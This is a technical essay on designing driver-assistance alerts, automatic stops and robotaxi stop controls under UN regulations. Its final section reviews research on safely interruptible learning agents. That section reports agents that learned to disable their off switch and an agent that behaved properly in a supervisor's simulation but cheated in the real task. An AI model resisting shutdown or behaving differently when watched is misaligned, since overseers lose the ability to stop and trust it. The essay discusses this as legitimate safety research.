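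A designer should put more effort into stating the driver's current duty in words than into making the lane graphics attractive. Text is slower to read than a familiar symbol, so it is best for a standing duty, such as holding the wheel. When steering support is suddenly lost, the driver can take in little more than one word, such as "Steer". The symbol should change shape whenever it changes colour, because some drivers cannot easily distinguish the colours and bright sunlight can wash them out for everyone.

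### Sound, vibration and too many alerts

A symbol on the instrument panel works only if the driver looks at it. A sound reaches her wherever she is looking, but it carries little detail, and loud music can drown it out. Vibration in the steering wheel reaches her only while she is holding the wheel, so a car that allows hands-free driving needs vibration in the seat. A light on the rim of the wheel is closer to her view of the road than the panel. The guidelines of the European research project MEDIATOR (2023) include lights in the steering wheel for transfers of control and ambient colours that indicate the mode.

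Using all of these for every change does not guarantee that drivers will notice it, as the missed deactivation in the 2020 study shows. Drivers in Gothenburg also failed to notice some changes, even though both displays came with sounds.

Frequent alerts also become less effective. Suppose worn markings interrupt lane centring once every two kilometres. At 120 km/h that makes 60 interruptions an hour, and if the car chimes when the support ends and again when it returns, the driver hears 120 chimes. Nearly every time, she is already holding the wheel and doesn't need to do anything. After hours of this, she is used to ignoring the chime, even when her hands are off the wheel.

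UNECE seems to accept that some alerts are more annoying than useful, since it lets drivers permanently silence the signal for a new speed limit. For the loss of steering support, reducing the number of interruptions is a better remedy than silencing the alert. For example, a system could stay in stand-by until it has detected good lane markings for ten seconds, which might turn a dozen short interruptions into one long one.

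The strength of an alert should then depend on whether anyone is in control. The table is a proposal along these lines.

| Event | Display | Sound or vibration |
|---|---|---|
| The driver switches the system on | Separate symbols for steering and speed, each showing stand-by or active | None |
| The driver switches it off | Both symbols change to "off" | One short tone |
| A boundary is coming up | The reason, such as "Lane markings end" | One soft tone |
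| Steering support ends, hands on the wheel | "Steer" | Short tone and a brief vibration in the wheel |
| Steering support ends, hands off the wheel | "Steer" and a light on the rim | Loud tone and seat vibration until she takes the wheel |
| Her own braking ends speed control | "Speed control off: brake pressed" | One short tone |
| Speed control ends while the car is closing on traffic | "Brake" | Loud tone |

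A driver who presses a button expects a result, so a quiet confirmation is enough. An accidental touch of the brake should have its own tone, because the Gothenburg drivers who ended the assistance this way did not realise they had done so. Loud signals are rare and always mean that the driver has to act at once.

### When the display goes blank

All of this depends on a working display. In February 2026 Honda recalled 65,135 electric cars from the 2024 model year (45,562 Honda Prologues and 19,573 Acura ZDXs) because the instrument panel and central screen could go blank while the car was being driven. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V112* (2026), the driver then loses the speedometer, warning lights and indicator lamps, as well as the rear-view camera image when reversing. Honda's filing cites two US safety standards, one on controls and displays and one on rear visibility.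 NHTSA (2026) adds a third, for electric vehicles, in its acknowledgement letter.

Honda estimated that one per cent of the cars, or about 650, had the defect. It had received 148 warranty claims and knew of no injuries. The cause was six software faults in the radio control module, the computer that sends data to both screens. Any one of them could crash the module.

Both screens depended on the same module, so neither could back up the other if that module failed. Moving the status symbol to the central screen as a backup would not have helped. Sending two cancel signals over one data bus has the same flaw.

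The fault was also hard to find because it came and went, and restarting the car could clear it, often leaving nothing for a mechanic to see. Honda began to investigate in June 2024, had not been able to reproduce the fault by January 2025, and learnt of the six defects only in December 2025. Improved software had gone into new Prologues in January 2025, more than a year before Honda decided on the recall.

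The filing doesn't mention driver assistance, but suppose lane centring is active when a panel like this goes dark. If the car normally indicates "off" by showing no symbol, the driver may think the assistance has ended, and then feel the wheel resist when she steers. If she assumes it is still running, she will get no visual warning when it ends. Regulation 171 requires "at least" an optical warning when the whole system fails, and a dead screen cannot show one.

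The second channel should bypass the computer that draws the screens. A small light on the steering wheel with its own wire from the driver-assistance computer, plus a buzzer or vibration motor, would work. Ordinary chimes may not be independent enough, because in many cars the radio or infotainment computer produces them too.

The driver-assistance computer must also detect when the display fails. The display can regularly send back the status it is showing, and if these replies stop or don't match the actual status, the computer should treat this as a failure. It should then alert the driver through the second channel, keep steering until she is holding the wheel, and then gradually stop steering. It should stay off until the display works again. The panel should also have a visible "off" symbol, which costs very little.

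### Lamps for people outside the car

Marker lamps on the outside of a car are supposed to show whether its automated driving system is active. A police officer who sees a driver reading cannot check the instrument panel, and the driver may be acting within the law in a Level 3 car with the system active but is neglecting their duty in a Level 2 car.

Mercedes-Benz has approval to use turquoise lamps in California and Nevada. It prefers this colour because people are less likely to confuse it with traffic lights or emergency lighting, and because SAE's recommended practice J3134 describes it for this purpose. Electrek reports that the lamps are in the front and rear lights and the outside mirrors. California's permit covers test cars, while Nevada also allows the lamps on production cars, beginning with the 2026 EQS.

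The UN's lighting experts are working on a separate regulation. A draft specification from June 2026, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS marker lamps* (2026), requires blue-green lamps at the front and rear, with a brightness of 50 to 300 candela at the front by day and 10 to 125 at night. The lamps come on automatically, only in fully automated mode, and nobody may switch them by hand. The ban on manual switching is essential because a driver could otherwise turn on the lamps to excuse using her phone.

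According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of a Japanese proposal from September, the lamps would improve social acceptance, make traffic enforcement easier and help emergency vehicles get through. So far there is little evidence for these benefits. *ADS Marker Lamps* reports high interest and positive feedback in customer studies, but Mercedes-Benz ran those studies itself, and positive feedback doesn't show that people behave more safely near the lamps.

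Korean researchers told the same UN group about displays that project messages for pedestrians. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, the messages shortened the time people took to decide whether to cross by 3.64 seconds, and people rated text above symbols, which fits the results for the notice inside the car. When the message indicated that the car was yielding, every participant decided to cross. This is impressive but also rather worrying, because if the driver then overrides the system with the accelerator, the message has to disappear at once, and someone may already have stepped into the road. A plain marker lamp shows only whether the driver or the system is driving, not whether the car will yield, so these results are not evidence for or against it.

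The main objection is that the signal could become worthless. In *Turquoise lamps on cars that cannot drive themselves*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith describes cars from more than one manufacturer in Chinese showrooms that have turquoise lamps but only Level 2 functions. Once some cars show the colour without an active automated driving system, a police officer who sees it can no longer infer that such a system is active. Smith takes no position on whether the lamps are a good idea, but asks regulators to watch for the colour on new, imported and retrofitted cars to keep the option open.

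Governments don't agree on the lamps either. At the October 2026 session, according to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan wanted to finish the regulation without delay, while the European Commission and the Netherlands had reservations about turquoise. Under one proposal, the lamps would light up only in countries that require them and stay off where they are prohibited. A car's lamps could then turn off as it crossed a border, even though the system was still driving. Older automated cars may have no lamps, so even if a lit lamp becomes good evidence that the system is driving, the absence of one would not show that a person is.

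A Level 2 car should not have a turquoise lamp, because its driver is responsible whether or not the system is active. A passer-by who thinks the driver is not responsible may expect the car to detect them when only the driver can.

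## Bring the car to a halt when no driver takes over

If the driver doesn't respond even to a clear warning because she is asleep, ill or absorbed in her phone, the system has to stop the car. The system also ends its assistance automatically when the car reaches a system boundary or a part fails, but in these milder cases the driver has to keep driving.

### How assistance ends at a boundary or after a failure

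UNECE sets a stricter duty to detect failures than to detect boundaries. A Level 2 system "shall be capable of" detecting failures that affect safety, including non-electrical ones such as a blocked or misaligned sensor. It "shall aim to" detect boundaries, a phrase UNECE uses where a system should generally succeed but cannot always do so.

| | System boundary | Failure of the whole system |
|---|---|---|
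| Example | Lane markings end | The main camera loses power |
| How assistance ends | In a controllable way, by a strategy the manufacturer describes | Gradually, if that is safe |
| State afterwards | Stand-by | Off |
| How it can return | Possibly by itself, once the car is back within the boundary | Only when the driver switches it on, after the fault has cleared |

If only one feature fails, the others may continue, provided they still meet the rules without it.

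Some boundaries are easy to detect. Wheel sensors give the speed, and a map combined with satellite positioning gives the type of road. Rain and worn lane markings are harder, because the system has to detect them in the same camera images it uses for steering. A neural network's confidence score is a weak guide, since it can be high even when the output is wrong. A separate check for unfamiliar images, like SMIRK's safety cage, can catch some of these errors.

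A dead camera stops sending data, and a radar covered in slush stops receiving echoes from signposts and barriers. A misaligned radar is harder to detect because it still produces plausible data. If it points one degree to the side, it places a car 100 metres ahead about 1.7 metres from its true position, which is half a lane. On a straight road, the software can detect this by tracking signposts, which should appear to move straight backwards. If they all drift sideways, the radar is probably misaligned.

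Fading out matters for braking as well as steering. Say the car is braking at 2 m/s² behind slower traffic when the radar fails, and the driver needs two seconds to start braking. If the system releases the brakes at once, the car ends up 14 km/h faster than if it had kept braking. If the braking fades evenly over the two seconds, the difference is 7 km/h.

When the system fails to detect that it has crossed a boundary, it carries on without alerting the driver. UNECE requires the manufacturer to describe how a system behaves if it stays active beyond its boundaries, and to demonstrate this where reasonable. It also forbids lane keeping from deactivating just because a wet or sloping road prevents the car from cornering as hard as the manufacturer has declared. This is sensible, because weak steering support in a wet bend is better than none. But the driver has to notice that the support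 is no longer enough, so the system needs to monitor whether the driver is watching.

### How long a car may drive with nobody watching

Regulation 171 sets a deadline for each step between the driver looking away and the car starting to stop itself. The table applies the 2024 text to a driver who looks down at her phone at 130 km/h and never looks up. The last row assumes braking at 4 m/s².

| Latest moment for each step | Time | Distance travelled |
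|---|---|---|
| Her eyes leave the road | 0 s | 0 m |
| The car asks her to look at the road | 5 s | 181 m |
| It repeats the request more intensely, with sound or vibration | 8 s | 289 m |
| It orders her to take control | 13 s | 469 m |
| The automatic stop begins | 18 s | 650 m |
| The car is stationary | 27 s | 813 m |

The final step comes at 18 seconds because the first escalated request comes at 8 seconds and UNECE allows ten seconds from then. If the order to take control comes as late as possible, the driver has only five seconds to obey it. The braking distance from 36.1 m/s at a deceleration of 4 m/s² is v²/2a = 36.1² ÷ 8, or about 163 metres.

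UNECE allows more time for a driver who has only taken her hands off the wheel. The system must issue the request to hold the wheel after five seconds, but may delay it by up to five more if it can confirm that she has not looked away.

| Latest moment for each step | Hands off | Hands off, eyes confirmed on the road |
|---|---|---|
| The car shows a request to hold the wheel | 5 s | 10 s |
| It adds a sound or vibration | 15 s | 20 s |
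| The automatic stop begins | 25 s | 30 s |
| The car is stationary, after braking at 4 m/s² | 34 s | 39 s |
| Total distance at 130 km/h | 1,066 m | 1,246 m |

The extra time is reasonable because a driver who is watching the road with her hands in her lap can respond faster than one who is reading. But a camera can only check where she is looking, and UNECE acknowledges that monitoring systems cannot directly assess whether her mind is on the driving.

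If she does both at once, the timeline for her eyes ends first. A driver who falls asleep with her head upright is harder to classify, because her face still points at the road. UNECE requires some strategy for drivers who give no input for a long time, and mentions drowsiness as an example. A designer should go further and count closed eyes as looking away from the moment they close.

A driver can also restart the count with a brief glance at the road, which may count as renewed attention after as little as 200 milliseconds. Someone who repeatedly reads for 4.8 seconds and looks up for 0.2 would watch the road only 4 per cent of the time without reaching the five-second limit. Manufacturers must have a strategy against repeated short glances away, but UNECE lets them choose its form. A running total would work well, for example by triggering a warning whenever the driver has spent more than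 half of the last 20 seconds looking away from the road.

These times are upper limits. A system may skip steps, combine them or begin with the order to take control, and sometimes should. Suppose the lane markings end 12 seconds after the driver looked down. Under the ordinary boundary rule, the system goes into stand-by, leaving nobody steering. The amendment that went forward for a vote in November 2026 makes an exception for the response to an unavailable driver, but at 12 seconds that response may not have started. If the system detects a boundary ahead while a warning is still unanswered, it should begin the stop immediately.

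When the boundary is on a map, such as the end of a motorway, the designer can plan the stop in advance. If the driver looks away within the last 813 metres and never looks back, the car would still be moving when it passes the boundary. The system should therefore warn sooner and wait less in that stretch.

The eye-monitoring timeline matters most in systems that omit the request to hold the wheel, as the first series of amendments allows, because the camera is then their only protection against inattention. The second series tightens driver monitoring, so designers of new cars should treat the 2024 times as the longest the rules will allow.

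### Where the automatic stop leaves the car

Regulation 171 covers the stop by referring to the "risk mitigation function" in UN Regulation 79 on steering. This function must bring the car to a safe stop, which leaves the designer to decide how hard the car brakes and where it stops.

Gentle braking gives the driver more time to wake up and traffic behind more time to react. But it also means that a system designed for driver supervision drives unsupervised for longer. At 2 m/s², the car needs 18 seconds and 326 metres to stop from 130 km/h, twice the time and distance needed at 4 m/s². A reasonable starting point is 4 m/s², because UN Regulation 157, which covers some Level 3 cars, uses it as the normal ceiling for the equivalent manoeuvre. The designer has to confirm the limit for a Level 2 car in the applicable series of Regulation 79.

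Where the car stops depends on whether the system can handle lane changes. If the system can propose or start them, UNECE requires the stopping function to be able to change lanes on motorways, and to move towards a slower lane or the emergency lane where this is possible and safe. A car that only keeps its lane may stop in its current lane, even if that is the fast lane.

A driver who approaches the stationary car at 130 km/h, reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² needs 147 metres to stop. On a straight road in daylight, she will usually see the car from at least that far away. She may not if it is beyond a crest or a bend, so a car that has a map should avoid coming to rest there.

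Moving over takes time as well. If each lane change takes eight seconds, including the three seconds of indicating that UNECE normally requires, a car in the left lane of a three-lane motorway needs 24 seconds to reach the hard shoulder on the right. At 80 km/h it covers 533 metres in that time. The system should therefore first slow down without stopping, and look for gaps while the car is still moving at a speed other drivers can cope with.

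The driver may also wake up while the car is stopping. She will probably grab the wheel, and the steering has to yield to her at once. Grabbing the wheel should not by itself end the braking, since a startled driver may not yet know where she is. The car should keep slowing until she presses the accelerator or confirms that she wants to drive.

UNECE requires the system to stay unavailable for the rest of the drive after prolonged inattention, at least if the inattention has led to more than one automatic stop. A driver who slept through one stop could therefore switch the system back on and fall asleep again. Locking the system after a single stop would be safer and would inconvenience her little, because she could still drive the car herself.

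### The same stop in a car that drives itself

Regulation 157 covers Level 3 cars that keep their lane automatically, and the introduction reproduced by MarkLines makes the system responsible for "all situations including failures". The original text limited these cars to 60 km/h, and later amendments raised the limit to 130 km/h. When the driver must take over, the system issues a transition demand. If the driver does not respond, the system performs a minimal risk manoeuvre that stops the car.

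Regulation 157 gives the driver, who was allowed to read, at least ten seconds before this manoeuvre begins, unless the car has a severe fault. Regulation 171 instead limits how long a Level 2 system may wait. At 130 km/h, a car travels 524 metres in ten seconds plus a stop at 4 m/s², and the system must be able to handle everything it meets on the way. A Level 2 system lacks that ability, yet it may travel further without any supervision (813 metres in the Level 2 example). This is a strong reason to issue Level 2 warnings earlier than the law requires.

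The UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted broader rules on 24 June 2026. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, the rules cover both features that rely on a fallback user, who must take over on request, and features that work without one. If a fallback user is missing or does not respond, the car must bring itself to a stop in a safe state, which the rules call a "mitigated risk condition".

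The two parallel texts are a global technical regulation, which countries have to write into their own law, and UN Regulation 185, under which authorities can approve cars. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the framework was expected to enter into force within about a month. Regulation 185 will take longer because the notification from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. It therefore cannot enter into force before the end of January 2027. More than a fifth of the participating countries would have to object to block it.

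The new rules rely less on fixed tests than Regulation 171 does. In the session reports attached to UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's representative explained that the new rules depend more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring of cars in use than on strict pass/fail criteria. The rules still include some numbers. A table in UNECE's *ADS* (2026), a proposed amendment to the global text, lists a deceleration of 4 m/s² and a fallback to a mitigated risk condition.

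SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposed that when the car leaves the conditions it can handle, features with and without a fallback user must both aim for a safe location that complies with traffic rules. SAE wanted the guidance to make clear that having a person in the car doesn't lower the standard for any feature. This seems right, because a passenger who might be able to drive doesn't make it acceptable for the car to stop on a level crossing.

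### When the car may refuse to switch off

The driver of a Level 2 car can switch the system off at any time. In a car that drives itself, the person who presses the off button may have just woken up, so switching off immediately could leave nobody in control.

In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council submitted a set of changes on this point, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises. The wording of the new rules could lead a reader to think that a system must start to deactivate whenever the user asks. For features that need no fallback user, the proposal would allow this only if the system can assess the user as available to drive. The handover would then go as follows:

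1. The car suspends films, games and anything else it offers only because it is driving itself.
2. It keeps full control and signals to the user in more than one way, for example with a light and a sound.
3. As she takes over, it gradually reduces its own control. If this makes the car's response unsafe, it may increase its control again.
4. If time runs out and she is still not ready, it ends the handover and tells her why. It then stops the car, or, if she was the one who asked to switch off, it may go on driving.

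The group also wants to change the test of whether the user is ready to take over. She would have to be in a position to operate the controls and respond appropriately to the handover, and she could look between several relevant areas instead of at only one. This is better than checking for a hand on the wheel, because a sleepy person can keep a hand there without being aware of the traffic.

The third step is the most contentious. A driver might swerve around a tyre on the road that the sensors have missed. If the software classifies her steering as unsafe and takes back control, it would steer her into the tyre. Regulation 157 lets the driver override the system at any time, and this should remain the rule when the steering input is firm and sustained and the camera shows that the driver is awake. Intervention is easier to justify when the input is weak or erratic, or when the driver's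 eyes are closed.

The new rules also contain no provisions for reactivation once a fault has cleared, according to a British list of problems in them. Without such provisions, a car could stop because of a faulty sensor, then drive off when the signal returns to normal a second later, while the passengers are opening the doors. Perez found the same omission in AI governance generally.

### Stop controls for passengers and safety monitors

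According to Holzer's *UN Adopts Regulations for Automated Vehicles*, the new UN rules require that passengers in vehicles without a driver's seat at least be able to request a stop. The car still determines when and where it stops.

When Tesla's robotaxi service began in Austin in June 2025, an employee, the safety monitor, sat in the front passenger seat of each Model Y and could stop the car with two touchscreen commands. "Pull over" sent the car to the roadside, and "Stop in Lane" halted it where it was. Futurism (2025) describes a video in which a car turns towards its drop-off point while a UPS truck is reversing into the same space. The car was already pulling over, so the "Pull over" command would not have helped. The monitor tapped "Stop in Lane", and the car stopped before it reached the truck.

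The episode shows that a touchscreen stop can work at low speed. If the monitor needs one second to find and tap the button, a car going 15 km/h travels 4 metres in that time. At 50 km/h it travels 14 metres, so a person who watches for danger all day needs a faster control, such as a brake pedal or a physical button under her hand.

Tesla's Cybercab has two seats and no steering wheel or pedals. Tesla's *Rider Guide* (2026) describes several ways to end a ride:

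| Control | What the car does |
|---|---|
| "Pull Over" on the touchscreen or in the app | Stops at the side of the road as soon as it safely can |
| STOP button between the ceiling lights | The same, and the passenger is connected to a support agent |
| Light pull on the door lever during the ride | Nothing |
| Full pull on the door lever | Opens the door and stops in the lane as soon as it safely can; at high speed, it may pull over instead |

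The STOP button therefore does not make the car stop where it is, and the guide is unclear about the button's purpose. One page reserves it for emergencies, but another lists it among the controls for situations that are "not immediately dangerous". Tesla tells passengers to use the door lever if danger is imminent or if the car does not pull over when asked.

Tesla has a reason for making the stop in lane hard to trigger, since a frightened passenger, a child or a prankster could otherwise halt the car on a motorway. The guide warns that ending a trip improperly can cause a crash. But the door lever is a poor place for the strongest stop, because a passenger who sees smoke will look for the red button rather than a lever meant mainly for opening the door. Using the lever also means opening a door while the car is still moving.

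A clearer design would have a button marked "Pull over" and a second one, under a cover, marked "Stop here". The cover prevents accidental use without hiding the function. At motorway speed, the second button could slow the car in its lane with the hazard lights on. The passenger would feel an immediate response, and the car would have a few seconds to move over if the next lane is clear.

The passenger also depends on software to stop the car. The lever releases the door mechanically, but the car's computer then has to stop the car and chooses whether to do so in the lane or pull over. If that computer has failed, all of the controls may fail too. A Level 2 driver would still have the brake pedal. A car without pedals needs an equivalent, such as a button wired to a separate brake controller that can stop the car even if the main computer doesn't respond.

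### Help from a distance

Someone outside the car can also stop it or get it moving again. A British paper from October 2026, in the same GlobalAutoRegs collection, sorts such remote support into four categories. The last column adds how well each category works as a way to stop the car.

| Category | What the remote person does | Value as a stop |
|---|---|---|
| Remote termination | Disables the automated feature until somebody lifts the ban | Good for a whole fleet, if each car first brings itself to a safe halt |
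| Remote fleet management | Observes, without driving | None |
| Remote assistance | Supplies information while the system goes on driving | Limited, because the car still decides |
| Remote driving | Drives the car | Good, as long as the connection holds |

UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* concerns the third category. A proposed text explains that "remote intervention" and "remote interaction" in the rules both mean help with tactical decisions while the system performs the whole driving task. For example, an agent might tell a car that it may pass a parked lorry, but the car would still have to check for oncoming traffic.

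Remote support is too slow to prevent a crash. With a video delay of a quarter of a second, a car at 50 km/h is already 3.5 metres beyond where the remote driver sees it, and it travels further while she reacts. Remote support is more useful once the car has stopped.

Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* (2025), written for police and fire crews, describes how Model Y robotaxis stop. If a car has a connection or hardware problem, it flashes its hazard lights rapidly and tries to pull over at the nearest safe place. After a collision or a police stop, it stays where it is until a Tesla employee has reviewed the incident. The employee can then move the car remotely or let it drive itself again. If the car is in a dangerous place and the employee cannot move it, a uniformed officer can show a badge to a camera in the door pillar and get permission to drive it.

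The fault that stops a car can also disable the methods for moving it. A car that halts because it has lost its connection cannot receive remote commands, and the officer's badge check needs a connection too. That leaves a phone call and a tow truck. A method that works without the network, such as a key that fire crews carry, would clear the road sooner.

A stationary car may still have its system switched on. Tesla warns emergency crews that a parked robotaxi may still be in autonomous mode. If it moved, it could kill a firefighter leaning under the bonnet. Tesla recommends putting chocks under the wheels and leaving a door open, because an open door keeps the car from driving off.

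### The Cruise collision and the cars that stopped in traffic

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her and stopped on top of her. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres at up to 11 km/h before its final stop. She survived with serious injuries.

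Cruise filed a recall notice for 950 cars with NHTSA a month later, explaining that the software had mistaken the crash for a side impact. The software was supposed to clear the road after a side impact, so it moved the car instead of keeping it still. California had suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October.

A wrong classification was enough to make the car move, even though its sensors could not detect whether the space beneath it was empty. Clearing the road is sensible when another car has scraped a door, but after any collision the car should stay still by default until it has positive evidence that the space is empty or a person has looked. Under Tesla's plan, which follows this principle, cars should stop and park after a collision and stay there until crews have finished their work at the scene.

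A stopped car can also cause problems. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco, and robotaxis from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. Waymo said afterwards that its cars treat a dead traffic light as an all-way stop, but sometimes send a request to remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. So many cars sent requests at once that the replies came late.

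A calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly this can happen. Thirty agents who each need 20 seconds per request can answer 90 requests a minute. If 150 arrive each minute, 600 cars are queued after ten minutes, and the last will wait at its junction for almost seven more minutes. On an ordinary day, the same thirty agents might be idle half the time.

Waiting for permission is a sensible precaution for a single car, but hundreds of cars waiting at once can block an ambulance. Manufacturers therefore have to consider what happens if a whole fleet stops at the same moment for the same reason. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission's candidate amendments to the new UN rules include an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. The British paper on remote support also suggests rules for how a car should perform when expected support does not arrive.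 At a dead traffic light, a car could creep forward after a set time, as human drivers do, provided its sensors are working and the junction is clear.

### Stop in the lane or drive on

Stopping in the lane ends the danger from the car's own movement but exposes the car to traffic from behind. Driving on to a safer place gets the car out of traffic but prolongs the danger from its movement. As a rough comparison, if the hard shoulder is 30 seconds away and help would take 20 minutes to reach a car standing in the lane, the wait is 40 times as long as the drive. Driving on is then safer unless each second of driving with the fault is more than 40 times as dangerous as each second of standing in the lane.

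Half a minute of slow driving is probably not very dangerous if the driver has fallen asleep and the car is working normally, but it could easily be dangerous if the car has lost its forward camera at 130 km/h. On a city street, where traffic is slow and other drivers can see the stationary car, standing still is much less dangerous, so there is more reason to stop at once.

| Situation | Better choice |
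|---|---|
| The driver does not respond, sensors and brakes work | Slow down and move to the shoulder or the slowest lane |
| The sensors to the side and rear have failed | Slow down in the lane with the hazard lights on |
| The forward sensors have failed | Brake in the lane, following the last reliable path |
| Something is directly in front of the car | Brake in the lane immediately |
| The car has hit a person or something it cannot identify | Stay still until somebody has checked |
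| The remote connection is lost, everything else works | Pull over |
| The car is on a level crossing or in a junction | Clear it first, unless the car has hit someone |

The row about a collision takes precedence over the others because moving the car when it should have waited can kill somebody, which is worse than the delay that waiting unnecessarily usually causes. An exception is a car that has hit a pedestrian and is standing on a railway line. Software should not judge that case by itself, so a remote agent with access to the cameras, or somebody at the scene, has to decide.

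Manufacturers could replace such estimates with data if they recorded how each automatic stop ended. The draft UN rules did not require enough of this data. SAE's *ADS* (2026) pointed out in April that they required a report when a car failed to reach a mitigated risk condition, but not when it reached one in an unsafe place or came into conflict with other traffic on the way. The draft also did not define an unsafe place. A car that stopped across the exit of a fire station would have counted as a success. Manufacturers should still log where each car stopped, how long it stood there, and whether anyone had to brake or swerve to avoid it.

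## Keep training from weakening the stop

A manufacturer that wants fewer takeovers can also use records of stops and takeovers to train the next version of its driving model. The model might then learn to avoid stops, for instance by keeping away from places where drivers intervene. Or it might copy something wrong from the recordings and drive worse in the seconds around a stop. The second problem is more likely today, but people have worried about the first for longer.

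### How interruptions can bias a learner

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and comes to prefer the actions that earn more. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and bring it inside. These shutdowns cut the average reward for a trip outside to 0.5, so the robot has an incentive to stay indoors, even though its owner cares more about the boxes outside.

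Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if, even after many interruptions, it eventually chooses the actions that would be best if nobody interrupted it again. They treat an interruption as a temporary change in the learner's own behaviour, as if it had chosen to brake, so that the interruption does not count as part of the task.

Whether this works depends on how the program learns. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods, both keep a table with an estimated value for each action in each situation. After every step they adjust one entry:

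new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (reward + γ × value of the next action)

α sets how far the estimate moves, and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. The methods differ only in the last term, where Q-learning uses the value of the best next action, whether or not it happened, while Sarsa uses the value of the next action that did happen, even if a human caused it.

Suppose a learning car can choose between two roads. Road A is worth 10 if the driver leaves the car alone and 4 if she intervenes, which she does half the time. Road B is always worth 8. Turning onto either road gives no immediate reward, and the discount factor γ is 1.

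| | Q-learning | Sarsa |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the next action if she leaves the car alone | 10 | 10 |
| Value of the next action if she intervenes | 10 | 4 |
| Estimate for entering road A | 10 | ½ × 10 + ½ × 4 = 7 |
| Choice | Road A | Road B |

Sarsa has learned to avoid the place where the driver interrupts it, even though it has no information about brake pedals or drivers. If the driver intervenes with probability p, Sarsa's estimate of road A's value is 10 − 6p, so it stops choosing road A once she intervenes more than a third of the time. Orseau and Armstrong fix this by updating Sarsa with an action drawn from the program's own policy (its rule for choosing actions) instead of the action the human imposed.

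Q-learning's indifference to interventions leads the car to keep choosing road A, even though A yields only 7 as long as the driver keeps intervening and road B would be better. Choosing A makes sense only if 10 is the right value for an undisturbed trip, and Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designer has specified the rewards correctly. If the driver intervenes because of a blind junction that the rewards don't account for, Q-learning will keep sending the car there, because the indifference that protects the stop also prevents the car from learning from it.

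The proof for Q-learning also assumes that the number of situations is finite and that the program keeps trying every action in each of them. No manufacturer would let a car try every action on a public road. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether their result extends to methods that search directly for a good policy.

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) showed that whether a reinforcement learning agent learns to disable its off switch can depend on the training algorithm. In a small grid world, agents trained with Q-learning or a repaired version of Sarsa left the switch alone. Agents trained with ordinary Sarsa or an evolution strategy, which searches for the policy with the highest total reward, learned to disable it.

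In another test, a supervisor first simulated the program's behaviour and aborted the real task if the simulation showed cheating. The evolution strategy produced a program that behaved properly in the simulation and cheated in the real task. The test was a toy problem with three situations, but the result is a good reason not to approve a driving model on simulation alone.

Q-learning keeps the protection only if the log records the action that the car carried out. If the log records the car's own command, "drive on", when the driver was braking, driving on appears to be worth 10 half the time and 4 the other half, so Q-learning also values road A at 7.

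### Several cars, and a learner that never notices the stop

Other cars can also learn from an interruption. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives a hypothetical example of two learning cars on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Adam often takes over to brake, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare to when Bob's car is very close. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely, despite a small penalty for the short gap. When it snows, Adam is afraid to brake even though his brake still works perfectly.

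El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that learners like Q-learning keep their protection if each car observes the actions of all the others. The protection fails if each car sees only its own actions, unless every car receives a signal whenever any of them is interrupted and leaves those steps out of its learning. On a real road, that would require cars from competing manufacturers to broadcast every takeover. The proofs also cover only learners that store values in tables, not neural networks, which El Mhamdi and colleagues left to future work.

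Both papers warn that deleting interrupted steps can also go wrong. If drivers take over whenever a cyclist swerves out and the manufacturer deletes all those moments, the remaining data make it look as if cyclists never swerve. Deletion is safe in El Mhamdi and colleagues' model because interruptions in that model don't depend on what happens next.

In *Enter the Matrix*, Riedl and Harrison (2017) propose hiding the interruption from the learner. When someone presses the stop button, the learner's inputs and outputs switch to a simulation, where it keeps doing its task and collecting reward while a human steers the real machine. Afterwards, a frozen copy of the learner drives the machine back to its task before the learner returns to the real world.

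In a grid-world test of this using Q-learning, the learner with an ordinary button learned to walk over and disable it. It then earned 9,945 points per trial, compared with 5,655 for a learner that trained without interruptions and was then interrupted 50 times. This seems to contradict the result for Q-learning, but here a person also moved the learner away from its task, and it probably treated the lost time as part of its environment. With the simulation, it never touched the button and earned 9,967 points, the maximum.

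The method assumes that the learner can't distinguish the simulation from reality, that interruptions are rare, and that the learner can't inspect or change the code that switches it into the simulation. Riedl and Harrison offer no formal proof. For a car, the simulation would have to model how the surrounding traffic moves from the instant the driver braked. That is far harder than copying a grid world, so it is simpler not to let the car learn while it drives.

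### What a takeover tells a driving model

*Learning from Mistakes* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes current models that combine vision, language and driving as relying on offline training from fixed datasets. A model that doesn't change during a drive can't discover by trial and error that some behaviour makes the driver less likely to brake. But manufacturers can collect data on takeovers, retrain and release the model, and repeat the cycle, which brings back the same feedback more slowly.

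Takeover recordings are ambiguous. A takeover label marks when a human took control, and the surrounding log can show what the model had planned and what the driver did instead. Neither shows why the driver intervened, whether she needed to, when the car's mistake began, or what would have happened if she had waited.

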